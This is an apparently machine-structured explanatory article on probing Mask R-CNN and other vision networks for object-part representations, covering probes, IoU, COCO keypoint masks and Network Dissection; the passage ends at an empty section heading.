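# Testing whether object detection networks represent object parts

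## What a detector computes and what it means to look for parts inside it

Object detection means locating the objects in an image and assigning each one to a category, such as "person" or "car". Modern detectors are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple arithmetic whose numerical settings are learned from labelled photographs. The training labels name whole objects, but the intermediate layers may also hold information about object parts, such as a person's arm or a car's wheel. Researchers test for this by training a very simple second model to locate the part from the output of one layer. Schwalbe (2021), in *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings*, applied such a test to body parts in Mask R-CNN, and knew of no earlier application to a detector of that size.

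### From a street photograph to boxes and masks

*Mask R-CNN* (He, Gkioxari and colleagues, 2017) extends an earlier detector, Faster R-CNN, which gives a category and a rectangular box for each object. Mask R-CNN adds a mask, which marks the pixels that belong to the object. For example, a street photograph scaled to 400 by 400 pixels, the size Schwalbe used, might show a pedestrian 60 pixels wide and 180 pixels tall walking past a parked car.

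The photograph first goes through the backbone, the part of the detector that turns an image into grids of numbers before anything is proposed or classified. In the version that most people download, PyTorch's *maskrcnn_resnet50_fpn*, the backbone is a 50-layer convolutional network called ResNet-50 with a feature pyramid on top, and the whole detector has about 44.4 million learned numbers. (A convolutional network slides the same small sets of weights across every position of its input.)

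*Feature Pyramid Networks for Object Detection* (Lin, Dollár and colleagues, 2016) introduced the pyramid so that one network could handle objects of very different sizes. The grids inside ResNet shrink from stage to stage, so that each position corresponds to 4, then 8, 16 and finally 32 image pixels in each direction. Coarser grids carry more information about what is in the image but less exact information about where it is. To combine both kinds of information, the pyramid starts from the coarsest grid, doubles its resolution by copying values, adds the ResNet grid of matching size, and repeats these steps down to the finest grid. A last convolution on each merged grid gives four outputs, P2 (finest) to P5 (coarsest), each with 256 numbers at every position.

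Next, a small region proposal network slides over the pyramid. At each position, it takes a few reference boxes of different shapes and computes a score for whether each box contains any object, along with a correction to the box's edges. It doesn't assign categories yet. About 1,000 proposals go on to the next stage. Several will overlap the pedestrian, some tightly and some with the feet cut off.

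The detector takes each proposal's numbers from a single level of the pyramid. For a box of width w and height h, Lin and colleagues compute the level as 4 + log₂(√(wh)/224), rounded down. For the pedestrian, √(60 × 180) is about 104, so the formula gives 2.89, which rounds down to level P2. An operation called RoIAlign then resamples the proposal's patch of the grid to a fixed size, which is 7 by 7 positions for the category and the box, and 14 by 14 for the mask in an example in PyTorch's source code. RoIAlign interpolates between grid positions, whereas older detectors rounded to the nearest one. Kaiming He and colleagues report that this change alone improved mask accuracy by a relative 10 to 50 per cent.

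The remaining components, called heads, process these patches. One head produces a score for each category and a refined box. After the detector discards near-duplicates, the mask head runs on the 100 best boxes. For each box, it produces a 28-by-28 mask for every category, and the detector keeps only the mask for the highest-scoring category. For the street photograph, the detector outputs one box and outline labeled "person" and another labeled "car", but nothing labeled as the person's head or the car's wheels.

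### Labels for whole objects only

Training adjusts the network to reduce the sum of three errors, one each for category, box and mask. The correct answers come from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs that Lin, Maire and colleagues describe in *Microsoft COCO* (2014). They expected part categories such as faces, hands and wheels to be useful for many applications, but they collected only whole-object categories, 80 of which are used in the detection benchmark. The pixels of a person's arm and torso therefore both carry the label "person". The backbone's earlier training doesn't supply body-part labels either, because PyTorch starts the backbone from weights trained on ImageNet, a collection for classifying images.

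COCO does include one kind of body annotation, keypoints, which are single points marking places such as the left shoulder or right elbow. Kaiming He and colleagues trained a variant of Mask R-CNN on them to estimate human poses, but the standard model never receives them. Any representation of arms or eyes in the standard model is therefore a by-product of learning to find and outline people. Such a by-product is plausible, because the mask error grows whenever a predicted outline leaves out an arm.

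### What one layer contains

The output of one layer for one image is an activation map. For the street photograph, the activation map at P2 has 100 by 100 positions and 256 channels, or 2.56 million numbers. Each channel is a 100-by-100 grid produced by one learned filter. At P2 each filter has 3 × 3 × 256 = 2,304 weights. At every position, the filter multiplies a 3-by-3 neighbourhood of the incoming map by those weights and adds up the results. An activation-map pixel is the list of 256 channel values at one position, and most work on object parts treats that list as the basic unit of evidence.

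A layer's resolution limits what can be located in it. Neighbouring positions at P2 are 4 image pixels apart, so a head 24 pixels high spans six positions. At P5 they are 32 pixels apart, so about 13 by 13 positions cover the photograph and the same head spans less than one. P5 might therefore be useless for drawing the head's outline even if it holds good information about the head.

The receptive field of an activation-map pixel is the region of the photograph that can affect its values. A 3-by-3 filter applied directly to an image has a receptive field of 3 by 3 pixels. A second such filter applied to the first one's output has a receptive field of 5 by 5, and the region keeps growing with depth. At P2, the receptive field is far larger than the 4-by-4 patch each position nominally represents, because the pyramid has already added in the coarser grids. The 256 numbers at the position of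 a pedestrian's wrist can therefore also depend on the sleeve, the torso and the pavement.

### Concepts, parts and varieties

A concept is a property or thing, such as "car", that has a name in ordinary language and that a person can mark in an image. Schwalbe's 2022 doctoral thesis, *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance*, which includes the 2021 study, ties concepts to entries in WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. An object part is a concept that is a piece of a larger object, such as a person's leg. Some papers call it a "sub-object" or "sub-part". Parts can have parts of their own, such as the eye in a head.

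A sub-concept is a variety of a concept that the network distinguishes from other varieties, such as "distant car". A part is different, since a leg is not a kind of person. The two are easy to confuse in practice, because a network could also distinguish varieties of a part, such as distant legs and near legs.

### Probes, IoU and cosine similarity

A probe is a simple model that a researcher trains to predict a concept from a layer's output while the network stays fixed. Probes are usually linear. To detect "arm", a linear probe multiplies each channel value at a position by a weight, adds the results and an offset, and marks the position as "arm" if the total is above zero. With three channels holding 2, 0 and 1, weights of 1, −1 and 0.5, and an offset of −1, the total is 2 + 0 + 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, so the probe marks an arm. At P2, such a probe has 257 parameters (256 weights and one offset),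 while the detector has 44.4 million. The weights form the concept vector (also called the "concept embedding"), a direction in the layer's 256-dimensional space that represents "arm".

The probe should be simple because a large one could learn to find arms largely on its own, and its success would then be weak evidence about the detector. Schwalbe gives a different reason, which is that a simple probe remains interpretable and adds no further complexity to a safety audit.

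To score a probe, researchers compare its predicted mask with a concept mask, an image-sized map of the pixels that belong to the part. The standard score is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two masks share divided by the area that either covers. If the concept mask has 100 pixels, the predicted mask has 80, and they share 60, the IoU is 60/120 = 0.5. Plain accuracy would be misleading. When an arm fills 4 per cent of an image, a probe that marks nothing labels 96 per cent of the pixels correctly, but its IoU is 0. A probe that marks the entire image has an IoU of 0.04.

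The same pixel error lowers IoU more for a small mask than for a large one. Shifting a 40-by-40 mask sideways by one pixel reduces IoU to 0.95, while the same shift reduces it to 0.6 for a 4-by-4 mask. For a collection of images, Schwalbe uses set IoU, which divides the total area of the intersections by the total area of the unions, though in practice she averages it over small batches. Within a batch, one close-up leg can outweigh several distant ones because it has more pixels. IoU scores for eyes and legs, or for near and distant people, are therefore not directly comparable.

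He and colleagues also use IoU during training, when they count a proposal as a match for a labelled object if the two boxes have an IoU of at least 0.5. The usual overall score, average precision, is also based on IoU. It runs from 0 to 100, and COCO averages it over a range of IoU thresholds. The PyTorch model scores 37.9 for boxes and 34.6 for masks.

Cosine similarity compares two concept vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖). It ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite directions). For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25 = 0.96. The vectors' lengths don't affect it, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a similarity of 1. Researchers use it to test, for instance, whether the vector for "arm" is more similar in direction to the vector for "hand" than to the vector for "eye". The comparison only makes sense within one layer, because channel 17 of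 one layer does not correspond to channel 17 of another.

### Presence, layout and use

Three questions about a layer are separate: whether it contains information about arms, how that information is laid out, and whether the detector uses it. A probe that locates arms well from P2 therefore does not show that the detector recognises people by their arms. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) provides notation for separating these questions. It splits a network into a function h, which turns an image x into the output of the chosen layer, and a function g, which turns that output into the prediction. A concept is a function c that gives each image a value between 0 (absent) and 1 (present).

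Presence depends only on h. We test for it by checking whether some function e, built on a probe, can recover the concept from the layer, so that e(h(x)) ≈ c(x). The restriction to simple functions matters because the raw photograph already contains all the information about arms, but in a form where no weighted sum of the three colour values at one pixel will find them. A good score for a linear probe shows that the layers up to that point have made the information easy to extract. A bad score is weaker evidence, because the layer could contain the information in a form that the probe cannot extract.

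Layout concerns the form e has to take. The review *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) describes how a concept may correspond to a single filter, a direction across many filters, or a cluster of activation-map pixels. Layout also covers whether near and distant arms share one direction, and whether the directions for related parts lie close together.

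Whether the detector uses the arm direction depends on g, the layers after P2. Those layers might produce the same "person" box without it, so a test of use has to measure how the output responds to a change along that direction. A probe score cannot replace this measurement. Lee and colleagues cite a definition under which only features that are important for the model's decision count as concepts. Under that definition, a network could not represent a concept that it does not use, so the important question of whether a network uses the concepts it represents would be settled by definition instead of by experiment. Lee and colleagues themselves work with the broader, linguistic definition.

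### The pedestrian-detection case

The Mask R-CNN study came out of a practical problem, how to demonstrate that AI-based perception in automated driving is safe. Schwalbe worked at the car-parts supplier Continental and the University of Bamberg, and the study was partly funded by KI-Absicherung, a publicly funded German project on this problem. Schwalbe's thesis describes the project's guiding example, an emergency-brake assistant that uses a neural pedestrian detector. The car may hit a pedestrian the detector misses, and a false detection makes it brake for no reason, which endangers the traffic behind.

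Engineers can state much relevant knowledge in words, such as "heads are usually attached to a person". They cannot check this rule against a detector that outputs only boxes for pedestrians and cyclists, because it does not output heads. With a probe that marks heads, a monitoring module can check the rule while the car is driving and flag any image where the probe marks a head but the detector reports no person there.

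That monitor only needs information about heads to be present in the detector, so it works even if the detector doesn't use that information. The main aim of the 2021 study was to check that the detector represents near and distant pedestrians in the same way, which is a question of layout. The thesis also lists the rule that "body parts are indicative for pedestrians, and street lights are not". To show that a detector's decisions follow this rule, an engineer would need evidence about which information the detector uses.

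## How labelled datasets of object parts are built

To train a probe for "arm", a researcher needs photographs with the arms marked. A concept dataset pairs each image with yes-or-no labels for a concept. One label per image ("this photograph contains an arm") is enough for some tests, but a probe that has to locate arms needs a label for every pixel. The dataset must also include plenty of image area without arms, because otherwise a probe could score perfectly by marking everything. The researcher must keep some images out of training and use them to score the probe.

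A mask is the most useful label for locating a part, but masks are slow to draw. Boxes are quicker to draw, but they fit thin, slanted parts badly. An arm 100 pixels long and 10 pixels wide at 45 degrees covers 1,000 pixels, while the smallest upright box around it covers about 6,050, so five-sixths of the box is background. A keypoint takes a single click but doesn't show how far the part extends.

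A program can sometimes place the labels. For a German collection of more than 50,000 traffic-sign photographs, Schwalbe wrote rules that put a box around individual digits on speed-limit signs. The signs follow a standard layout, so in a 48-by-48-pixel crop the "3" of a 30 km/h sign always falls in about the same 12-by-18-pixel box. Fixed positions don't work for elbows, because people bend, turn and stand behind cars.

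### Part datasets with hand-drawn masks

PASCAL-Part, from 2014, adds part masks to about 10,000 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2010, an older benchmark for object detection. For *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2016), Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari changed its labels considerably before using it to test whether filters respond to parts. They ignored a part's position on its object, so "front-left wheel" and "back-left wheel" both became "car wheel". They joined neighbouring pieces, such as the upper and lower arm. They dropped parts whose width and height averaged 15 pixels or less, such as eyebrows, and parts with ten or fewer examples, such as the bicycle headlight, which had one. This left 105 parts of 16 kinds of object. Finally, they replaced each mask with the box around it, because their test compared boxes.

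Any count of how many parts a network represents depends on choices like these. Keeping eyebrows, for example, would have added a part that a network is likely to fail on, and would probably have lowered the share of parts found.

PASCAL-Part has no masks for car door handles, so a filter that responds to door handles would appear to respond to nothing in particular. To find filters that respond to unlabelled parts, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also showed people the ten images of each object class that activated a filter most strongly, and asked them what, if anything, the highlighted regions had in common.

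Bau and colleagues released Broden in 2017 together with NetDissect, a method for testing filters. Broden combines several earlier datasets, including PASCAL-Part, and has about 63,000 images and nearly 1,200 concepts. These include more than 200 object parts, as well as colours, textures, materials and whole scenes, so a researcher can check whether the same filter responds to wheels, to stripes or to the colour red. Small parts lose detail, however, because studies with Broden have used images of 224 by 224 pixels. The pedestrian from the street photograph, who is 180 pixels tall in a 400-pixel image, would be about 100 pixels tall at that size, with eyes about 2 pixels wide.

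Newer datasets cover more objects or finer parts:

- PartImageNet (2022) has part masks for 158 ImageNet categories in about 24,000 images. Its 40 part labels are broad, so all four-legged animals, for instance, share one set.
- PACO (2023) has 641,000 part masks, mostly for everyday objects. It distinguishes 456 combinations of object and part, such as the handle of a mug, across 75 object categories.
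- SPIN (2024) adds roughly 200 categories of parts of parts to about 10,000 PartImageNet images.

None of the three centres on people, which makes them less useful for a pedestrian detector than for work on animals or household objects.

### Body-part masks from COCO keypoints

Few large datasets had real photographs and labels as fine as body parts, and Schwalbe still counted only a few in 2022. The 2021 study therefore derived masks from COCO's keypoints, which required no drawing by hand. COCO has 118,287 training images and 5,000 validation images, with more than 1.7 million keypoint labels for over 150,000 people. The images average about 560 by 490 pixels, well above Broden's resolution. Mask R-CNN was trained on COCO, so its images also resemble what the detector normally processes.

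Schwalbe trained the probes on COCO's training images and tested them on its validation images, so the test photographs were new to both the detector and the probes. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues had deliberately tested on photographs from their detector's own training set, to give parts the best chance of showing up in the network.

Schwalbe chose five concepts that appear in both Broden and COCO: leg, arm, foot, hand and eye. Continental's *annotation_to_sizes*, a documentation page for the study's code, lists COCO's 17 keypoints: the nose and the left and right eyes, ears, shoulders, elbows, wrists, hips, knees and ankles. The program draws an arm or a leg as straight lines between neighbouring joints, for example from shoulder to elbow to wrist, and an eye as a dot on its keypoint.

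Hands and feet have no keypoints of their own, so the program draws a dot on the wrist for "hand" and on the ankle for "foot". A probe for "hand" is therefore a probe for wrists. Schwalbe's thesis uses the more accurate names "wrist" and "ankle" in a later table of results.

The program sets the width of lines and dots to 0.025 times the person's estimated height in pixels, because a nearby arm is thicker in the image than a distant one. For the 180-pixel pedestrian, this gives 4.5 pixels, or about one position of the activation map at P2. If the program cannot estimate a height, it uses 0.025 times the image height, which is 10 pixels for an image 400 pixels high.

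Before an image goes into Mask R-CNN, the program pads it with zeros to make it square and then scales it to 400 by 400 pixels. For example, a photograph 640 pixels wide and 480 high gains 160 rows of zeros and then shrinks by a factor of 0.625, so a person 288 pixels tall becomes 180 pixels tall. Without padding, scaling the photograph to a square would make the person a third taller relative to their width. The padding leaves a quarter of this input empty. For the two smaller networks in the study, AlexNet and VGG16, the scaled image is 224 by 224 pixels.

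The same method can produce masks for other body parts. Schwalbe's thesis approximates a face from the eyes and nose, and a head from those points plus the ears. The guide to the code, Continental's *MS COCO*, shows how to build such a dataset. By default, the code keeps only images whose licences allow commercial use, so the resulting dataset draws on only part of COCO.

These masks mark which pixels belong to an arm but don't separate one person's arms from another's. If two people stand close together, their arms can merge into one region, and the mask no longer shows how many arms there are. For tasks that need the position of each part, Schwalbe suggests replacing the mask with a map that has a soft peak at the centre of each part, with the peak scaled to the person's estimated height. This suits eyes but not arms or legs, which have no obvious centre for a keypoint to mark.

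### Estimating a person's height in pixels

COCO doesn't record how tall a person would be in the image if they stood upright. The height of the person's box is an unreliable substitute, because the box is much shorter than their standing height if they are sitting or their legs are outside the picture. By default, the code's height function, documented in Continental's *annotation_to_tot_height*, doesn't use box measurements.

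Schwalbe instead estimates height from the distances between keypoints. The method starts from formulas that predict a person's full height h from the length l of one part of the body, with both in metres:

h = s·l + c

Here s is the slope and c is a fixed offset. The photograph supplies only the length in pixels, l_px, and the number of pixels per metre is unknown. To find it, the method assumes that every person is 1.7 metres tall:

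1. The assumed height gives the real length of the body part, l = (h − c)/s.
2. Dividing the length in pixels by the length in metres gives the scale, f = l_px/l = s·l_px/(h − c).
3. Multiplying the scale by the assumed height gives the height in pixels, f·h = s·l_px/(1 − c/h).

Suppose a bone has s = 2.4 and c = 0.6 (invented values) and measures 60 pixels in the image. In a person 1.7 metres tall, that bone would be (1.7 − 0.6)/2.4 = 0.458 metres long. The scale is then 60/0.458, or about 131 pixels per metre, so the person is about 223 pixels tall, which is 0.56 of the height of a 400-pixel-high image.

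Continental's *keypoints_to_lengths* gives some of the coefficients in the code, including s = 3.72 and c = 0.4486 for the upper arm, and s = 4.46 and c = 0.5694 for the lower arm. For a person 1.7 metres tall, these imply an upper arm of about 34 centimetres and a lower arm of about 25, which is plausible for an adult.

The assumption that everyone is 1.7 metres tall enters the final formula only through c/h, so it has no effect when c is zero. For the upper arm, assuming 1.5 metres instead of 1.7 raises the estimate by only 5 per cent. Proportions matter more, because an error in s changes the estimate by the same percentage.

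For the long bones, Schwalbe took the formulas from archaeology, where researchers use linear models to estimate a person's height from a single bone, and averaged the coefficients for men and women. The relation between height and the distance from wrist to wrist comes from educational material. The proportions of the head come from guides for artists, such as the rule that a head is about five eye-widths across. For relations that involve the box around a person, Schwalbe estimated the numbers by hand.

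Both the 2021 study, as Schwalbe reprints it in the thesis, and Continental's *lengths_to_body_size* mistakenly omit s from the final formula, giving it as l_px·h/(h − c). With the upper-arm coefficients, that version would make a person with a 30-pixel upper arm only 41 pixels tall, whereas the full formula gives 152. The mistake is probably limited to the written formula. Schwalbe inspected the results by hand and judged the sizes correct to within about 10 per cent, which would be impossible if the program left out a factor of 3.72.

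When the keypoints give several lengths for the same person, the program calculates a height from each and keeps the largest, because foreshortening makes a limb that points towards or away from the camera look shorter than it is. Suppose the person in the worked example also has a forearm that points partly towards the camera and measures only 20 pixels. The lower-arm coefficients then give a height of 134 pixels, compared with 223 from the other bone. Their average, about 178, would still be too low. If foreshortening were the only source of error, every estimate would be either correct or too small, so the largest would be the best.

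However, other errors can make an estimate too large, and taking the maximum then selects the largest overestimate. The code corrects for one such error. The artists' rule puts the height of a head at 1.5 times its width, but COCO's ear keypoints often make the head look too wide, so the code uses a factor of 1.1 instead.

### Four size categories

To test whether a network represents near and distant people in the same way, Schwalbe sorted people into categories by their estimated height relative to the image. Within each category, the tallest person appears less than twice as tall as the shortest.

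| Category | Height relative to image | Height in a 400-pixel image |
|---|---|---|
| Far | 0.20–0.38 | 80–152 pixels |
| Middle | 0.38–0.71 | 152–284 pixels |
| Close | 0.71–1.33 | 284–532 pixels |
| Very close | 1.33–2.50 | 532–1,000 pixels |

The person in the worked example has a value of 0.56, which is in the "middle" range. A value above 1 means the whole person would not fit in the image, as in a portrait that shows only the head and shoulders. Schwalbe discarded people outside the four ranges.

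The program could estimate a height for about 46 per cent of COCO's person annotations. The rest either have no keypoints, as is common for very small people and crowds, or have only unconnected keypoints, such as a single wrist at the edge of the picture. Schwalbe used only the far, middle and close categories in the experiments. For each of the five body parts, each of these categories contains more than 10,000 annotations in the training set and more than 300 in the test set.

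There are many more far people than close ones, which partly helps because a far person's mask has fewer pixels. If a person appears twice as tall, a dot or limb in their mask covers four times the area. Schwalbe concludes that the far and close categories contain similar total numbers of marked pixels, so neither should dominate when a probe trains on all sizes together.

The categories differ in more than size. Close-up photographs mostly show the upper body and rarely include feet, so a difference between near and far results could also come from poses or from how much of the person is visible. "Far" is defined by a person's size in pixels, which depends on the camera's zoom and the person's height as well as their distance. No category includes anyone below 80 pixels in a 400-pixel image. A pedestrian far down the road could easily be smaller than that, so these data cannot be used to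 test how a detector represents the most distant pedestrians.

### Errors in the sizes and masks

A 10 per cent error in the estimated height rarely changes a person's size category, because each category spans nearly a factor of two. It only affects people close to a boundary. For example, someone whose true relative height is 0.36 belongs in "far", but an estimate of 0.396 would put them in "middle".

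Children are a more serious problem. Schwalbe reports that the method overestimates their height and therefore draws their body parts, including their eyes, too large. One likely cause is that children have large heads for their height. If a child's head is a fifth of their height, a formula that assumes a seventh would overestimate the height by 40 per cent, and the maximum rule would then select that estimate. Schwalbe calls the approximation inherently unfair for this reason and advises against using it to train models for critical applications. The bias also affects tests, because a probe that outlined a child's eye correctly would get a lower IoU against a mask that is too large.

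The maximum rule also fails when all of a person's measurable lengths are foreshortened. The estimate is then too small, so the lines are too thin and the person may end up in a more distant category. When only unconnected keypoints are available, the marks are usually too large. A lone wrist gets a dot 10 pixels wide whatever the person's size. For someone 100 pixels tall, the correct width would be 2.5 pixels, so the dot covers 16 times the intended area.

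Hidden body parts produce both false positives and false negatives in the labels. If annotators marked a knee and an ankle that are behind a parked car, the program draws the lower leg across the car door, because keypoints don't show where the car begins. If they left the knee out, the program cannot draw the leg properly, and visible pixels of the leg count as background. People in crowds who have no keypoints get no masks, so when a probe correctly finds their arms, the result counts as an error.

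Even with perfect keypoints and a correct height, the masks resemble stick figures. Each line's width is 0.025 times the person's height, or 4.25 centimetres for someone 1.7 metres tall. If a thigh is 13 centimetres wide and the line runs down its middle, a probe that marked the whole thigh would have an IoU of only about 0.33. The probe can partly adapt because it trains on the same thin lines, but a layer with coarse resolution cannot reproduce them. IoU scores on this dataset therefore measure agreement with rough masks. They are more useful for comparing networks at similar resolution on the same body part than for judging how precisely one network locates a limb.

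Better masks are easier to make now than they were in 2021. Segment Anything, a segmentation model that Meta released in 2023, can outline an object from a single click, and COCO's keypoints could serve as the clicks. But a click on an elbow might refer to the sleeve, the arm or the whole person, so someone would still have to check which one the model had outlined. The model's mistakes at the edges of body parts would also become errors in the dataset.

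## Testing filters, clusters and learned features as part detectors

When part masks are available, the easiest test is to check whether any single filter in a layer has high values on arms and low values everywhere else. This requires no probe, because each filter already produces its own grid of numbers. If such a filter exists, the layer contains information about arms in an especially simple form. Otherwise, the information may be absent or spread across many filters.

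### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated this check. Their method compares every filter in a layer with every concept in Broden:

1. Run all the images through the network and record the filter's activation maps.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5 per cent of the filter's values exceed, counting every position in every image.
3. Scale each activation map up to the size of the image by interpolation, and mark the pixels that reach the threshold.
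4. Compute the IoU between the marked pixels and the concept masks over the whole dataset.

On a grid of 100 by 100 positions, like the one at P2, 0.5 per cent is an average of 50 positions per image. In most images, a filter for wheels would not exceed its threshold at any position, but in a few it would do so at hundreds.

A filter counts as a detector for a concept if its IoU with that concept is above 0.04. If several concepts meet this threshold, the filter is labelled with the one that has the highest IoU. The layer's score is the number of different concepts that its filters match. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the counts but not the ranking of networks.

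The 0.5 per cent rule limits how high the IoU can go, so a cut-off of 0.04 is stricter than it seems. Suppose a filter marks 0.5 per cent of the pixels in the images that count towards the score. If the concept covers 20 per cent of those pixels, the IoU cannot exceed 0.5/20 = 0.025, even if every marked pixel is correct. If the concept covers 0.01 per cent, as eyes might, the limit is 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. Under this assumption, only concepts that cover between 0.02 and 12.5 per cent of the pixels can pass, so the rule, more than the network, may explain why a test finds no "eye" filter.

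To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed people the image patches that activated each filter most strongly. Among filters in AlexNet's fifth and last convolutional layer whose meaning people could agree on, raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels and 91 per cent of labels written by humans. In the first layer, they accepted 37 and 82 per cent. Colours and textures dominated the first two layers, while the fifth had more filters for objects and parts. Of the four architectures tested, ResNet matched the most concepts, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet.

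Bau and colleagues also tested whether individual filters match concepts better than random mixtures of filters do. They applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of AlexNet's fifth layer, so that each new channel was a weighted mixture of all the old ones. A rotation loses no information, and a network that undoes it in the next step produces the same output. But the number of concepts with a matching channel fell by 80 per cent. Training had therefore aligned some concepts with individual filters, which would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

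The same result limits what we can conclude from a filter count. Suppose one channel responds to wheels and another to grass. After a 45-degree rotation, one new channel contains their sum and the other their difference (both scaled down), so neither responds to wheels alone. A linear probe would detect wheels equally well before and after, because its weights can compensate for the rotation. Network Dissection therefore measures how information is arranged across channels, so a low count is only weak evidence that the information is missing.

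### From filter peaks to part boxes

Most of the networks that Bau and colleagues dissected classified whole images, and none were object detectors. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues instead studied a version of AlexNet that was first trained to classify ImageNet photographs and then fine-tuned for detection. It was part of an early type of detector that crops each candidate region, stretches it to a fixed size and runs the network on the crop.

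The test turns each filter into a detector for a given part. Every local peak in the filter's activation map becomes a candidate box, scored by the height of the peak. At first, the box is the receptive field of that position. In the fifth layer, the receptive field covers most of the object, so it is far too large for an ear and the wrong shape for a leg.

A regressor, a simple model that predicts numbers, corrects the box using weighted sums of the peak's position and the activation values in the 3-by-3 neighbourhood around it. These sums give the box's shift, width and height. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a separate regressor for every combination of filter and part. They reasoned that a filter should get credit if it consistently responds at the same place relative to the part, even when its receptive field fits the part badly.

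A corrected box counts as a match if its IoU with a labelled part is at least 0.4. Precision is the share of boxes that match, and recall is the share of labelled parts that have a matching box. Average precision (AP) summarises precision across all levels of recall. A filter gets a high AP for "wheel" only if it finds most wheels and rarely responds to anything else. With the best single filter for each part, the fifth layer had a mean AP of 6.1 without the regressor and 19.0 with it.

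One filter might respond to wheels seen from the side and another to wheels seen at an angle, so Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also searched for groups of filters. Because 256 filters can form far too many groups to try them all, they used a genetic algorithm, which starts with 200 random groups, scores each by its AP, and forms new groups by mixing the better ones and making random changes. After 100 rounds, the groups for the fifth layer contained 19 filters on average and raised the mean AP to 24.2. Groups of the same size made from the individually best filters reached only 18.8, because those filters often detected the same examples. Using all 256 filters gave 9.2, because most of them added false boxes.

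### Which parts emerged

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues said that a part "emerges" if the best group of fifth-layer filters has an AP above 30. By this standard, 34 of the 105 parts emerged. The AP of the selected groups varied greatly between parts:

| Part | Layer 1 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle's body | 73.6 | 87.3 |
| Horse's torso | 49.6 | 72.3 |
| Cat's head | 16.8 | 59.1 |
| Person's head | 6.6 | 58.2 |
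| Horse's leg | 6.5 | 33.0 |
| Person's hair | 4.0 | 30.6 |
| Person's arm | 3.7 | 13.2 |
| Cat's eye | 0.6 | 5.6 |
| Person's foot | 0.4 | 2.6 |

For a person's head, the algorithm chose a single filter, and adding others did not help. Filters clearly failed as detectors of arms and feet, which matter for the later work on Mask R-CNN.

Larger parts generally scored better, with a correlation of 0.7 between a part's relative size and its AP. The exceptions included bicycle wheels and people's heads, which cover only about 20 per cent of the object but had an AP of around 60.

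Under a more lenient standard, a part passes if a group of filters finds over half of its examples, however many false boxes the group produces. Of the 105 parts, 71 passed. For many parts, then, the layer has filters that respond to most examples but also to many other things.

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues acknowledge that several of their choices made a positive result more likely. They cropped each photograph to the labelled object, so responding to a fence in the background could not lower the score of a filter for cow heads. They also tested on the network's training photographs, added the regressor and the search for groups, and used an AP threshold of 30, which they describe as generous.

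The regressor probably helped too much in some cases. A first-layer filter covers 11 by 11 pixels and responds to features such as edges and colours, so it cannot recognise a torso. First-layer filters had an AP of zero for horse and cow torsos without the regressor, but adding it raised the AP for horse torsos to 49.6, well above the threshold for emergence. The crops line up with the animal's outline and a torso fills much of the crop, so a regressor given the peak's position can predict a reasonable box almost wherever the peak is. The high scores for torsos and bottle bodies therefore don't show that any filter represents those parts. The evidence for heads is more convincing because their scores rise steeply between the first and fifth layers.

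The test could also miss parts. A group of filters pools its boxes, so one filter's response cannot count against another's. If the network represents an arm as high values in some channels and low values in others, pooling boxes will not find it. The count of 34 also excludes the earlier layers, although the cat's eye had an AP of 12.0 in the second layer and only 5.6 in the fifth.

### Effects of depth and training

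Mean AP for the selected groups rose through AlexNet's five convolutional layers, from 9.6 to 14.4, 19.1, 21.1 and finally 24.2. The last layer of VGG16, a deeper network fine-tuned for the same detection task, reached 26.1.

The detection networks that started from ImageNet weights already had most of their response to parts before detection training began. AlexNet trained only to classify ImageNet photographs had a mean AP of 23.2 in its last convolutional layer, one point below the detection version. For VGG16 the gap was four points. AlexNet scored lower when it was trained to recognise scenes such as beaches and kitchens (18.1) or trained for detection from random starting weights (18.2). Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that the detection dataset was too small to train the network well by itself. Mask R-CNN's backbone also starts from ImageNet weights, so a successful probe doesn't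 show that detection training created the representation.

### Human judgement and the filters that matter most

In the second half of the study, two expert annotators looked at the ten images in each object class that activated each filter most strongly. Between them, they covered all 256 fifth-layer filters and 16 classes, and they named a concept if at least seven of the ten highlighted regions showed it. On average, 7 per cent of the filters (about 18 of 256) matched a part of the object class. Another 3 per cent matched background such as grass or road, and 10 per cent matched something else, often a colour or texture. Most of the remaining filters had no recognisable meaning.

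Some filters responded to the same part throughout a class but to different parts in different classes. One responded to wheels in photographs of cars, legs in those of cows and paws in those of cats. Labelling it a wheel detector based only on the car photographs would have been wrong.

By this test, 59 of the labelled parts emerged instead of 34, along with nearly 30 parts that PASCAL-Part doesn't label, such as a bicycle's spokes. The human test is easier to pass because only a filter's ten strongest responses have to match the part. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues think this may explain why earlier researchers, who looked at a few striking images, believed that filters for parts were common.

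They then measured how much each filter contributes to recognising a class by setting its activation map to zero and recording how far the class score fell. A filter counted as discriminative if the fall was more than twice the standard deviation of the falls across all 256 filters. On average, only 9 filters per class met this standard. Removing those 9 together lowered the average class score of 69.2 by 48.6, while removing the other 247 or so lowered it by 28.8.

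About 40 per cent of the discriminative filters matched a part, compared with 7 per cent of all filters. That is only about four filters per class, but it suggests that part filters are much more common among the filters the network relies on. Another 30 per cent matched other things, mostly pieces of a part or several parts together.

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also blacked out whole parts in the photographs. They found that removing parts with a higher AP tended to lower the class score more, with a correlation of 0.65, and concluded that the network learns the parts that help it recognise objects. However, part size is a serious confounder, as it has a correlation of 0.87 with the fall in score and 0.7 with AP. The three correlations imply that the correlation between the fall in score and AP is only about 0.1 when size is held fixed. Size could therefore account for nearly all of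 the relationship, even if wheels and heads are real exceptions.

### Clusters of activation-map pixels

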